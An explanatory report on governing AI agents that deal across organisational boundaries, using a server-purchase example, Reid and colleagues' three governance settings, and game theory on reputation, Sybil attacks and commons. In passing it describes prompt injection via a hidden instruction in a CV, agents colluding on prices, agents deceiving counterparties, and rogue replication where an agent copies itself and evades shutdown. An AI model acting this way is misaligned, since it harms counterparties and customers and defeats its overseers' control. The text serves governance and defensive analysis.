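# Governing AI agents across organisational boundaries: one operator, shared environments and the open internet

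## Agents, operators and the three settings

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Organisations use them to write code, answer customers and handle purchases, and some now deal with agents that belong to someone else. A company can inspect, correct and switch off its own agents, but not those of a supplier or customer. When something goes wrong between two companies' agents, each company may have only part of the record.

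The Australian government commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The study sorts deployments into three levels by how much common governance binds the agents that interact. Most of the practical questions about oversight change from one level to the next.

### What an agent is, and who stands behind it

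At the core of an AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system that powers chatbots. Software around the model, which engineers call a harness, turns the model's output into actions such as a web search or a payment, and feeds the results back. The agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. That loop separates an agent from a chatbot that answers a single prompt: an agent with the task of finding a server computer can search a catalogue, discover that the machine is out of stock and try another seller. The harness may also include checkpoints where the agent must wait for a person's approval. Chess engines and self-driving cars run loops of their own, but they do one job, whereas an agent built on a language model can take on almost anything that comes as text. (Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" and "negotiate" for patterns of behaviour, without implying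 human-like understanding or intent.)

The operator is the organisation that deploys an agent and can configure, watch and stop it. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The two are often the same, but when a traveller books through a travel company's agent, the traveller is the principal and the company is the operator. The counterparty is the person, organisation or other agent on the other side of an interaction. A vendor that runs an agent for a company is not a counterparty in this scheme; Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and its client as jointly deploying one agent.

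Two agents interact whenever one can affect what the other does or knows, even if they never exchange messages. A file that both can edit is enough. Reid and colleagues note that different employees' assistants may already interact this way through shared documents, calendars and code.

### One purchase, three counterparties

Suppose a buyer at an engineering firm asks a purchasing agent that the firm runs to buy new servers. The agent first consults a colleague's agent in the IT department, which holds the technical specification. It then goes to an online marketplace and bargains with a supplier's agent under the marketplace's rules. The supplier is short of stock, so the purchasing agent searches the web and finds an agent offering the same servers on behalf of a broker unknown to both the firm and the marketplace.

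The firm is the operator and the buyer is the principal throughout; only the counterparty changes. The example is slightly ahead of current practice. Reid and colleagues report that agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers.

Each counterparty puts the purchasing agent in a different setting. The pair of interacting agents with the least governance in common determines the setting, so one weakly governed link is enough to change it for the whole system.

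When the purchasing agent deals with the colleague's agent, it is in a **single-operator setting**, where one organisation governs every agent. Reid and colleagues call this "singular governance". The firm set both agents' goals and permissions and controls the network between them. It can trust the colleague's agent because it knows where that agent came from.

The marketplace is a **shared environment**, or "federated governance". Several organisations deploy agents under common rules, but each governs only its own agents. They share an agreement covering obligations, liability and disputes, as well as infrastructure such as message formats and identity checks. The participants may draw up the rules together, as partners in a joint software project might, or one party may set them for everyone, as in a marketplace. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for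 multi-agent systems* (2026), the government's summary of the study, compares this setting to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because a shared framework applies across the border.

When the purchasing agent deals with the broker's agent, it is in the **open-internet setting**, or "open environments". No body governs both sides, and no one vouches for the broker. Operators can still create some order by voluntarily adopting the same standards, which Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance. But the firm cannot assume that this broker has done so, and Reid and colleagues treat distrust as the default in this setting.

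The boundaries between the settings are not always clear. Reid and colleagues let "organisation" mean any unit with governing authority, down to a division or a team. If the IT department had its own budget and its own rules for agents, the colleague's agent could belong in a shared environment even though everyone involved works for the same firm. Reid and colleagues also put customers who have accepted a company's terms of use in the shared environment, but only if the company can rely on them to keep to those terms; the rest belong to the open internet. By that reasoning, a marketplace that admits anyone and enforces none of its rules would belong to the open internet too.

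An agent's capability does not affect which setting it is in. A simple agent that takes requests from strangers is in the open-internet setting, while a far more powerful one that operates only within the company's network is not.

### Two protocols and one attack

Two open protocols provide standard ways to connect agents to one another and to tools.

A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent find another through a published "agent card" listing the other agent's abilities and address, then delegate a task to it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The delegating agent receives the card, a task number and progress updates, but Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains that it cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan.

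MCP (Model Context Protocol), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares it to a USB-C port. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

The purchasing agent might use MCP to query the firm's inventory and A2A to request a quote from the supplier's agent. It could also use A2A with the colleague's agent and the broker's agent, so the setting can't be identified from the protocol. The broker's agent can comply fully with A2A even when no agreement obliges the broker to deliver any servers. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the available controls depend on how much governance the agents share, whatever their architecture, task or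 scale.

A common protocol also doesn't make the content of a message safe. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant's CV that contains a hidden instruction for the screening software to approve it. The attack is hard to rule out because language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, as the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*.

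### Attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation

Suppose the servers arrive with half the memory the IT department needed and cost more than the buyer meant to pay. Reid and colleagues identify four governance practices that interactions between agents make harder, and this purchase involves all four.

**Attribution** means establishing which agent caused an outcome and which principal is accountable for it. Perhaps the colleague's agent left the memory field blank, the purchasing agent filled in a usual value, and the supplier's agent interpreted "standard configuration" according to its own catalogue. Each step was reasonable given the information available, and there may be no decisive error. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. Even when the agent is known, the principal may not be. If five employees share the account the purchasing agent uses, the log may show which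 agent acted but not whose order it was. With the broker, the firm may have a complete transcript but not know who the other agent's principal is.

**Authorisation** means ensuring that each action falls within a mandate that a principal has granted. Reid and colleagues use their own example of a server purchase to show how this can fail without an attacker. A buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000, and technical trouble stretches the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it misses the correction and closes the deal above the new limit. If the other agent had belonged to a colleague, the firm could have reversed the order. Here the seller has a commitment to act on, and the buyer's practical recourse is the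 marketplace's dispute process.

Mandates also have to apply when an agent delegates work. If the purchasing agent starts a second agent to arrange freight, the second agent needs its own authority, generally a narrower part of the purchasing agent's. A spending limit set for servers should not authorise the second agent to spend on trucks.

**Oversight** means watching agents closely enough that the responsible people can understand them and intervene. Keeping logs does not achieve this unless someone can read them in time. The buyer could follow a short exchange with the colleague's agent, but could hardly follow overnight bargaining with forty suppliers' agents. Even with enough time to read, the reasons for a decision would be scattered across the records of several agents, some held by other companies. Intervention is also limited, because the buyer can halt the purchasing agent at any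 moment, but the supplier's agent keeps running and any commitment already made to it remains in force.

**Evaluation** means testing whether a system is fit for purpose, before and during use. The firm might run its purchasing agent through a hundred mock orders without a fault, and the IT department might do the same with its own agent. The two agents could still order the wrong machine when working together, because each was tested with complete information and never had to handle the other's omissions. The firm therefore has to test them as a pair. It needs the supplier's cooperation to include the supplier's agent. It had never encountered the broker's agent before the day of the purchase, so it can only test with stand-ins and hope that they resemble that agent. Test results can also become outdated, since a supplier can replace its agent between orders.

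### When an operator misjudges its setting

An operator may not know which setting it is in, though the discussion so far assumes that it does. Suppose a retailer builds a customer-service agent to answer questions and handle refunds, designing it for human users and testing it with them. The single-operator setting seems the obvious classification because the system contains one agent and the retailer controls it.

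Then a customer sends their own agent, which might be a web browser with an AI agent inside or a personal assistant built on OpenClaw, a free framework for such agents. The retailer has changed nothing, but its agent is now part of a larger system that includes software the retailer did not choose and cannot inspect. Reid and colleagues warn against treating such a system as if it still had one operator. The interaction belongs to the shared environment if the customer has logged in and accepted terms that the retailer can rely on, and to the open internet if the request comes from an anonymous visitor. Reid and colleagues report that consumer agents are starting to turn up as users of such services, but this does not establish how often it happens.

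The retailer's tests are much less useful at that point. A person who wants a refund will try a few arguments and give up, but an agent can easily rephrase the request hundreds of times. Over a long exchange, the two agents may also adapt to each other in ways that no test with human customers would have revealed. The retailer may not notice, because the exchange could look like an ordinary customer conversation in its records.

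Reid and colleagues point out that the retailer cannot force customers to declare their agents or keep agents to a separate interface, because an undeclared agent can use the interface meant for people. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites set to keep software out, burden human customers, and capable agents increasingly solve them. It therefore seems safer for an operator to classify a system by who could use it than by who it was designed for. The engineering firm should do the same, since a supplier's sales representative can hand a negotiation to an agent without telling anyone.

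An operator's classification of its system can also be correct at first but soon become wrong. In the marketplace, the supplier's agent might send a link to finish the negotiation on another channel. If the purchasing agent follows the link, it leaves the medium that the common rules cover. Reid and colleagues call this failure substrate escape. The firm still believes that its agent is trading in the marketplace, and may learn otherwise only when it tries to use the dispute process.

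## What an organisation can see and control in each setting

The engineering firm can switch off its purchasing agent whoever the counterparty is, but most of its other options after a bad purchase depend on the counterparty. Reid and colleagues examine attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation in each of the three settings and ask who can act when something fails. Their conceptual analysis draws on how agents work and what rules and infrastructure exist, and does not measure how often failures occur.

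Four of the five authors had already studied the simplest setting. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, looked only at agents that a single organisation configures and deploys. They argued that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own, and picked out six ways for this to happen:

- An error passes from agent to agent, and each one builds on it.
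- Agents misread each other, lose information or get stuck in a loop.
- Agents built on similar models all fail on the same input.
- Agents agree with each other's mistakes when they should be checking them.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or will do.
- Each agent pursues a sensible goal of its own, and the joint result is poor.

The 2025 study left agents under separate governance to future work, which the 2026 report takes up.

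### How a risk becomes a failure

Reid and colleagues' 2026 report describes every failure with the same causal model, which the server order from the previous section can illustrate. The firm's agents pass requests to each other in free text. This is a **risk factor**, a condition that makes failure more likely, though a system with one may still work well. The colleague's agent leaves out the memory figure, the purchasing agent guesses it, and the firm orders the wrong machine. This is the **failure mode**, the specific way the system goes wrong.

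A **prevention control** acts before the failure. The firm could replace free text with a form that blocks any order without a memory figure. A **recovery control**, such as a cancellation window, limits the damage once the failure has begun. An **assurance activity** checks that the other controls work. The firm might submit a test order without the figure to see whether the form blocks it. All of these rely on **foundational controls** such as logs and agent identities.

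The same control can be easy to apply in one setting and impossible in another. The firm can require its own agents to use the form immediately. It can require the supplier's agent to use it only if the marketplace adds the form to its rules, and even then the two companies may interpret a field such as "deadline" differently. It can only ask the broker to use the form, and the broker can ignore the request.

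Reid and colleagues offer a selection of controls for each failure, which they say is incomplete. They do not prescribe controls, because the right amount of protection depends on how much harm a failure would do. The model can help a firm find gaps in its defences, but it contains no probabilities, so it cannot help the firm decide which gap to close first.

The table shows who can act on each practice in each setting.

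| Practice | Single-operator setting | Shared environment | Open-internet setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The operator can join all the logs. | Each operator holds part of the record. The shared rules can require compatible logs and identities. | Operators can identify their own agents and those that join the same identity scheme. |
| Authorisation | The operator can withdraw an agent's authority and often undo its action. | No operator can reverse a deal alone. The shared rules can provide a cooling-off period. | The operator can limit its own agent. No one can order a stranger's agent to stop. |
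| Oversight | The operator can see everything but may not keep up. | Whoever runs the environment can look for patterns across operators. | No one can watch all the agents. Volunteers can pool what they see. |
| Evaluation | The operator can test the whole system. | Participants can test their agents together. | The operator can test its own agent against simulated attackers. |

### Attribution

Even a firm that owns every agent may struggle to work out which one caused a bad outcome. Its log may have gaps, or may be complete but too tangled for anyone to find the decisive step. Better records help with both problems, but not when several reasonable steps combined to cause the harm. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest deciding in advance who answers for each agent or process, so that accountability doesn't depend on identifying the cause. They also recommend a separate identifier for every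 running copy of an agent, since two copies of the same program can do different things.

In the marketplace, the problem is combining the two companies' records. The firm's log may show that the purchasing agent asked for a "standard configuration", while the supplier's log shows how its agent interpreted that. To reconstruct the order, an investigator needs both logs, identifiers that match across them and some assurance that neither company has edited its log. A marketplace can require all of this, for example by making participants sign their records cryptographically. Signing commits the supplier to its account of events, but that account could still be false.

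On the open internet, no one has the authority to issue identities to every agent, so a broker's agent that cheats the firm can return the next day under a new name. The firm can give its own agent an identity that others can check, but this mainly helps them decide whether to trust the firm. Companies that host agents can identify the ones on their own platforms, but they have no commercial reason to identify agents that people run on their own computers.

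### Authorisation

Some authorisation failures can happen with only one operator. Suppose the firm's freight agent isn't allowed to make payments, so it asks the finance agent to pay a haulier. The finance agent has permission and complies, because language models tend to treat incoming requests as legitimate. Reid and colleagues call this a confused deputy, a problem that predates AI agents. Another failure occurs when someone shuts down the purchasing agent but the freight agent it launched keeps booking trucks. The firm can fix both itself by checking authority at every sensitive action and by making sure that shutting down an agent also shuts down every agent further along the chain.

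As with the order that exceeded the buyer's lowered limit, the firm can't on its own undo a deal with another company. Leaked customer details are a worse problem because, unlike a purchased server, they can't be taken back. The marketplace could require both agents to restate the terms in a fixed format before closing a deal, then allow a cooling-off period. A firm could also require a person to approve large purchases. These measures slow trading, which removes some of the benefit of using agents.

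The most extreme authorisation failure could occur on the open internet, where an agent might copy itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, so that it keeps running after its task is over. Reid and colleagues call this rogue replication. No one could enforce a shutdown everywhere, and the copies' actions might still be traced back to the firm. The firm can cap its agent's spending and number of copies, or choose a model that is not capable enough to replicate. But AI labs and safety researchers are mainly responsible for establishing which models lack that capability.

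### Oversight

A single operator has access to everything its agents do, but keeping up is difficult. Reviewers facing a constant stream of approval requests start to approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skill to judge the work at all. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's load and pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds it. The firm can also add orders it knows are bad to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

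In a shared environment, a company could read everything its agent produces and still miss a problem caused by how several companies' agents interact. Suppose five sellers use pricing agents in the same marketplace. Each agent finds that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, so all five settle on high prices without exchanging a message. Each seller sees its own agent responding sensibly to the market, but someone with all five price histories could see that customers are overpaying. The sellers also profit from the high prices, so they have little reason to look for the pattern.

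Reid and colleagues give this job to the marketplace, which can require sellers to share monitoring data and can suspend trading when prices move together suspiciously. This works only if the marketplace is neutral. If it runs its own selling agents, Reid and colleagues treat it as another participant. That leaves open who would check a participant that also holds everyone else's data.

No such referee exists on the open internet. Operators could pool their observations voluntarily, but methods for detecting patterns from partial data are at an early stage. Agents might also drift into a shorthand that people can't read, because it is efficient. The firm can require its own agent to write a plain-language explanation of each exchange, though the explanation may not match the reasoning behind the agent's actions. Even if someone spotted a failure spreading between platforms, many operators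 would have to act together to stop it, and it is unclear what legal protection they would have for interrupting each other's business.

### Evaluation

A single operator can run the joint tests its agents need in a copy of the environment where they will work. It can run many rounds of interaction and deliberately cause faults, for instance by feeding one agent corrupted data. In 2025, Reid and colleagues built their advice around validity, which includes whether a test measures what it is supposed to and matches what happens in practice. They recommended combining several kinds of evidence and increasing the system's exposure to real consequences in stages.

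Testing is still hard because the number of possible situations grows very quickly with each added agent, and because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so testers must repeat each test many times. Reid and colleagues conclude that even when one organisation controls everything, a wide gap remains between what developers test and what happens after deployment.

In a shared environment, the firm can test with copies of its own agent in place of the supplier's, but testing with the supplier's actual agent would be better. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may be reluctant to take part in joint tests because their agents are commercially sensitive, and suggests that governments could help arrange them.

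Testing a stranger's agent is limited by what tests can prove as well as by the firm's access to the agent. One example is enough to show that an agent can deceive, but no number of honest exchanges shows that it can't, especially if its owner benefits from hiding the ability. The environment also changes, so a booking agent that passed its tests against a handful of rivals may face dozens six months later. Reid and colleagues distinguish what an agent can do from what it tends to do under given conditions. The less a firm knows about those conditions, the more it has to prepare for what a capable, hostile counterparty could do. Testing against such a counterparty can show how well the purchasing agent holds up, but not how this particular broker will behave.

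### Narrowing the agent or joining a standard

A firm can decide to stay off the open internet. For firms that deploy agents there, Reid and colleagues describe two approaches that lead to very different agents.

One approach is to narrow what the agent can do. The purchasing agent might be able to copy a broker's quote into a fixed form but not accept it or pay. The firm can make the agent follow a written procedure and answer only from approved documents. It can then have some testers play a hostile broker and others play the agent's own model trying to break out of its limits. This approach suits customer-service portals and document processing. It also makes the agent less flexible, since an agent that can't close a deal leaves much of the buyer's work undone.

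The other approach keeps the agent's broad abilities but has it look for counterparties that follow the same voluntary standards. This is the polycentric governance mentioned in the previous section. The agent must find such counterparties, verify that they follow the standards, and connect to supporting services such as identity registries and reputation systems. In effect, the agents create a small shared environment as they interact.

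Most of those services are immature, and some can be manipulated. In a Sybil attack, for example, one party poses as many independent participants and vouches for itself. Agent identities also lack an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, the free service that made secure connections near-universal on the web by issuing certificates automatically. A broker with a genuine identity can still be dishonest, so Reid and colleagues advise treating counterparties as untrusted even when they meet the standards.

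A firm can narrow its agent's permissions today without anyone's help, and the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted already tightly restrict their public-facing agents. Joining a standard helps only if enough others join, and the agent still needs limits. It therefore seems sensible to start with a narrow agent and widen its permissions for particular counterparties as ways of checking those counterparties improve.

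### Two other ways to divide the problem

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents are trying to achieve, whereas Reid and colleagues sort by who governs the agents. **Miscoordination** occurs when agents share a goal but fail to work together. **Conflict** occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals fail to reach an outcome that would have left some of them better off and none worse off. **Collusion** occurs when agents cooperate when they are supposed to compete.

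They then list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- **Information asymmetries:** one agent knows something that another doesn't.
- **Network effects:** a small change in a few agents, or in the links between them, alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- **Selection pressures:** training or competition favours undesirable behaviour.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops.
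- **Commitment and trust:** agents miss mutual gains because they can't make credible promises.
- **Emergent agency:** a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- **Multi-agent security:** the connections between agents create new openings for attackers.

Hammond and colleagues say that these factors may overlap and may not be exhaustive.

One of their experiments shows that two agents with the same goal can each follow their rules correctly and still get in each other's way. They trained one language model on American rules for letting emergency vehicles pass, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which require the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. They built this conflict into the experiment, so it doesn't measure how often real agents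 would disagree.

Sorting by goals also reveals problems that the three settings can hide. A firm might use one agent to check another's work, but the check is worthless if the two collude, which can happen even with a single operator. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues introduces failures of incentive only in the shared environment. Yet one of its examples there is a team of agents, all belonging to one organisation, that uses up a common daily budget for an online service because no agent has a reason to save. Their 2025 list had included this kind of failure under a single operator. Agents with one owner and one budget hardly count as separate organisations, even if the term covers any unit with its own authority, as Reid and colleagues could reply. An operator should therefore check its own agents for competing goals too.

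Hammond and colleagues also argue that perfecting each agent would not be enough, because an agent that faithfully serves its principal can still have a damaging conflict with an agent that faithfully serves someone else. If they are right, the firm can't solve the problem by improving its purchasing agent alone.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with each other. They classify these economies by origin (whether people design the economy on purpose or it emerges as more people use agents) and by permeability (how far events inside the agent economy affect the human economy and vice versa). They expect a highly permeable economy to emerge by default.

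Permeability means that agents' trading can also affect people whom the three settings leave out. A shopper who has never used an agent pays more if sellers' agents collude. To limit the damage from a crash, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. They accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless. They also expect that the volume of trading will require monitoring by automated "oversight agents", but only as part of a wider system of governance. The paper does not test these proposals.

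They also argue that no single actor controls how permeable the economy is, because it results from everyone's choices together. This complicates Reid and colleagues' account, in which an organisation enters a shared or open setting by choosing to operate there. The retailer whose customers began sending agents made no such choice. Reid and colleagues do warn about that case, so the two accounts differ partly in emphasis. But a company that reviews its setting only when it launches something new would miss a change like this.

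### How well the three settings hold up

The single-operator setting assumes that the operator can see its whole system. A firm that buys its model from a vendor can't, because the vendor decides how to train the model. Reid and colleagues answer that the operator needs authority over the system but doesn't have to carry out every control itself. This clarifies who governs the agent, but the firm still can't see the whole system. Much of today's oversight depends on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and training for better performance can make that reasoning harder to follow. Reid and colleagues cite the documentation for Anthropic's Fable 5, which discusses this tendency. They list the problem as unsolved even for a single operator, because keeping reasoning readable requires vendors and agent developers to cooperate.

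A system can also span several settings at once, as the purchasing agent's does. Classifying the whole system by its least governed link is a useful warning, since a malicious instruction from the broker could reach the colleague's agent through the purchasing agent. It is less useful for choosing controls, because the firm would gain little by treating its own IT department as an outside party. Reid and colleagues also say that the governance available depends on which boundary each link crosses, which seems the better guide in practice. The firm can choose controls for each link separately and still treat the broker's message as untrusted wherever it travels inside the company.

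The account of shared environments has a larger gap, because Reid and colleagues do not examine cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules. They consider a supplier's agent that starts to deceive without instructions, but not one that deceives because the supplier told it to. Some of the same controls would help in that case, including logs that reveal tampering. Others rely on participants to report their own agents, which a dishonest supplier would not do.

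Reid and colleagues based the scheme as a whole on published research and on conversations with people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and agent start-ups. Those conversations reflect mid-2026, when companies rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, even internally. The analysis of the other two settings therefore relies more on experiments, existing markets and reasoning than on experience with such deployments.

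Some of the report's conclusions follow from its definitions and need no measurement. For example, the firm can't switch off the supplier's agent in a shared environment. But no one has compared how often each failure occurs in each setting, or how much harm it does. It is also unclear how much of the problem is new. The report calls some of the failures genuinely new, while the government's summary of Reid and colleagues says that none is entirely new and that agents make them faster, larger and harder to catch. The answer affects how far lessons from older automated systems apply, but incident records can't settle it yet. Public databases mostly contain failures that made the news, and companies rarely report the ones they catch internally.

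## Theory: identity, reputation and shared resources without a central authority

Economists, political scientists and computer scientists studied dealings between strangers long before AI agents existed. Many of their results are proofs, which hold wherever their assumptions do. Agents can break those assumptions because operators can copy them almost for free, they act quickly, and they lose nothing themselves when punished.

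### Repeated deals

Suppose the engineering firm and the broker trade repeatedly, and either can cheat in any deal. Each earns 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other earns 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and label the payoffs T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3) and P (punishment, 1). In a single deal, cheating earns more whatever the other side does.

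Repetition can make honesty worthwhile. Say the firm is honest until the broker cheats once, and then cheats the broker forever. The discount factor, δ, measures how much the next deal counts relative to this one. It is simplest to think of it as the probability that there will be a next deal. An honest broker can expect R/(1−δ) in total. A broker that cheats gets T once and P from then on, or T + δP/(1−δ). Honesty pays at least as well if

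δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Here that gives (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so the threat works if another deal is at least as likely as not.

If the broker can take a new name for free after every deal and the firm trusts newcomers, the broker earns 5 every time by cheating. No value of δ then makes honesty more profitable.

| Chance of another deal (δ) | Always honest | Cheats and keeps its name | Cheats and changes its name each time |
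|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 25 |

Speed has two opposite effects on this result. Agents that trade every minute have more future business to lose, which raises δ. But they may also be able to cheat several times before the firm reacts, and the formula assumes that the firm retaliates after one bad deal. If the broker's agent can cheat ten times first, δ¹⁰ has to reach 0.5, so δ has to be at least 0.93.

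The formula also assumes that whoever decides to cheat bears the loss. An agent has no income to lose, so retaliation deters cheating only if it harms the agent's principal and the principal can change what the agent does.

### The cost of distrusting newcomers

When people can change names freely, the obvious response is to distrust anyone new. Friedman and Resnick (1999, journal version 2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed the losses this distrust causes. In their model, members of a large group play a prisoner's dilemma with random partners, and newcomers replace a fraction α of the players each round. Everyone can see the full record attached to each name, but no one can tell a newcomer from a cheat who has come back under a new name.

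If names are permanent, players can punish whoever cheated in the last round, and everyone cooperates as long as α is at most one half. When players can change names freely, the group could instead threaten to stop cooperating permanently if anyone cheats. This works in theory, but a single mistake or troublemaker ends cooperation for good. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who compared many groups sharing fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, did not find one that relied on permanent retaliation.

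A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who must accept it, so a good record becomes worth more than a fresh name. If players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), established players in the model must cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2−α), or about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population with occasional mistakes, provided α is below 0.3.

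The 5% loss matters because it comes from mistreating newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. This also happened in real markets, where some eBay sellers waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before shipping but shipped to established buyers immediately.

AI agents fit parts of this model badly. The model gives each player one name at a time, but a broker could run a hundred agents that build good records through small honest deals and then all cheat on large orders in the same hour. Dues would deter this only if they cost the broker more than the cheating earned. Operators may also start a new copy of an agent for each task, which pushes α above the range that the proof covers. It therefore seems better to attach reputation to the principal, though investigators still need a separate identifier for each copy.

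The assumption that everyone sees an accurate record is also doubtful. eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, which they apparently avoided for fear of getting it in return. Reid and colleagues report that agents built on language models give praise too much weight when they combine reports about a counterparty. No reputation system in use both corrects for this bias towards praise and resists Sybil attacks.

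Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to avoid mistreating newcomers. One is to charge an entry fee for each name. In the broker example, with δ at 0.5, the fee would have to be at least 4, which is more than an honest deal earns. A fee high enough to deter a rich cheat can also keep out honest participants who have less money.

The other is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary approves only one name per person in each marketplace. It uses a cryptographic method, similar to signing a sealed envelope through carbon paper, that prevents it from learning which name it has approved. This restores almost full cooperation without revealing who anyone is, but the intermediary must be able to tell whether two applicants are different people.

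### Telling strangers apart

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard it is, without a trusted authority, to verify that different identities belong to different participants. In the paper's model, participants know each other only through their messages. Network conditions are unusually favourable, since every message arrives and no one can block anyone else. Even so, a participant can only test strangers itself or rely on others to vouch for them, and both methods fail.

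To show that two names belong to different parties, a test has to demand something one party couldn't do under both names, such as solving two hard computing puzzles at once. But a party with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants. If the tests happen at different times, even a weak attacker can pass them one after another under as many names as it likes.

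Vouching has similar problems. If a newcomer needs five vouchers, five colluding attackers can admit unlimited fake identities. If honest participants don't coordinate their tests, even one attacker with minimal resources can present a different name to each group of five. With 100 honest participants, the attacker can get 20 names accepted this way.

Preventing all this would require three things:

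- All participants have nearly the same resources.
- Everyone tests all identities at the same moment.
- The number of vouchers required is larger than the number of faulty participants in the whole system.

Douceur argued that no large system can meet these conditions. AI agents make the first condition even less realistic, since one operator may run a single agent on a laptop while another rents a data centre. Agents also make fake identities more useful. Hammond and colleagues note that the cost of training an AI system can be spread over millions of copies, and each copy can hold its own conversations and build its own history. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers identified only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, although owning many agents is not in itself an attack.

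Despite this result, an open system can avoid Sybil attacks without a single identity authority for the whole internet. Some systems already rely on an authority implicitly, for example by using internet addresses that a central body allocates. Douceur warned that changing such a mechanism can remove the protection without anyone noticing. A firm can also avoid the problem in deals where the number of participants doesn't matter. If the purchasing agent pays only after the servers arrive and pass inspection, it hardly matters how many names the broker uses, but extra names become a serious problem if the agent trusts the broker because of fifty recommendations, since the broker could have made them all.

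Even a trusted authority needs a way to ensure that each party gets only one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for this. In practice someone has to check manually or in person, which can be slow and expensive. The authority also has to cancel lost and stolen identities. Credential systems for agents face the same task.

### Sharing a resource

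Strangers can harm each other even if they never make a deal. Suppose hundreds of purchasing agents query the same free price database. Each gains from querying more often, but together they can overload it. Economists call this a commons problem, which arises when it is hard to keep people out of a shared resource and each person's use leaves less for the rest.

Elinor Ostrom identified conditions that long-lasting commons tended to share. According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, they first appeared in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) and are usually absent where commons failed. In a later wording, they are:

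- Clear boundaries define the resource and who may use it.
- The rules suit local conditions, and users' costs are in proportion to their benefits.
- Most people affected by the rules can help change them.
- The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
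- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
- If the resource is part of a larger system, governance works in nested layers.

Michael Cox and colleagues later reviewed more than 100 studies, and about two-thirds supported the pattern. Because this evidence comes from comparing existing communities, it can't show that adopting the conditions would rescue a failing commons.

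Laboratory experiments isolate some of the causes. Ostrom and colleagues gave eight people tokens to invest in a shared resource whose returns fell with overuse. The group would earn the most by investing 36 tokens in total, but standard theory predicted that it would invest 64. Groups that couldn't talk invested more than 64. Groups that could talk face to face and chose to set up their own penalties reached 90% of the best possible return, after subtracting fines.

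Agents in a shared environment could meet many of Ostrom's conditions. The marketplace knows who its members are, can give them a say in the rules, and can monitor usage automatically. On the open internet, agents can easily change names, which undermines the first condition, known membership, because no one can tell how many users there are. It also undermines gradual penalties, because an offender with a new name is treated as a first offender. Even with stable names, a warning or a small fine achieves little unless it reaches a principal who cares about it. It is also unclear whether conversation helps agents as it helped people who could see each other. Researchers can explore this question with commons simulations that use language models.

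### What "polycentric" originally meant

Reid and colleagues describe a form of polycentric governance for the open internet that rests on voluntary standards, although the term originally described arrangements with more legal backing.

Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, traced the term "polycentricity" to essays that the philosopher Michael Polanyi published in 1951. Polanyi contrasted an order that one authority directs with one in which many participants act independently and adjust to each other within a general system of rules. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) applied the idea to American cities and argued that having many independent local governments was not necessarily chaotic or wasteful. Reformers wanted to merge these overlapping governments into one large authority.

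They did not claim that such arrangements always work well. To work well, each government has to match the scale of the problem it handles, and governments have to cooperate where this benefits them all and have some way to settle their conflicts. In 1972 Vincent Ostrom conceded that the earlier paper had seriously neglected the general system of rules. Someone has to enforce laws, so some officials need the power to impose penalties.

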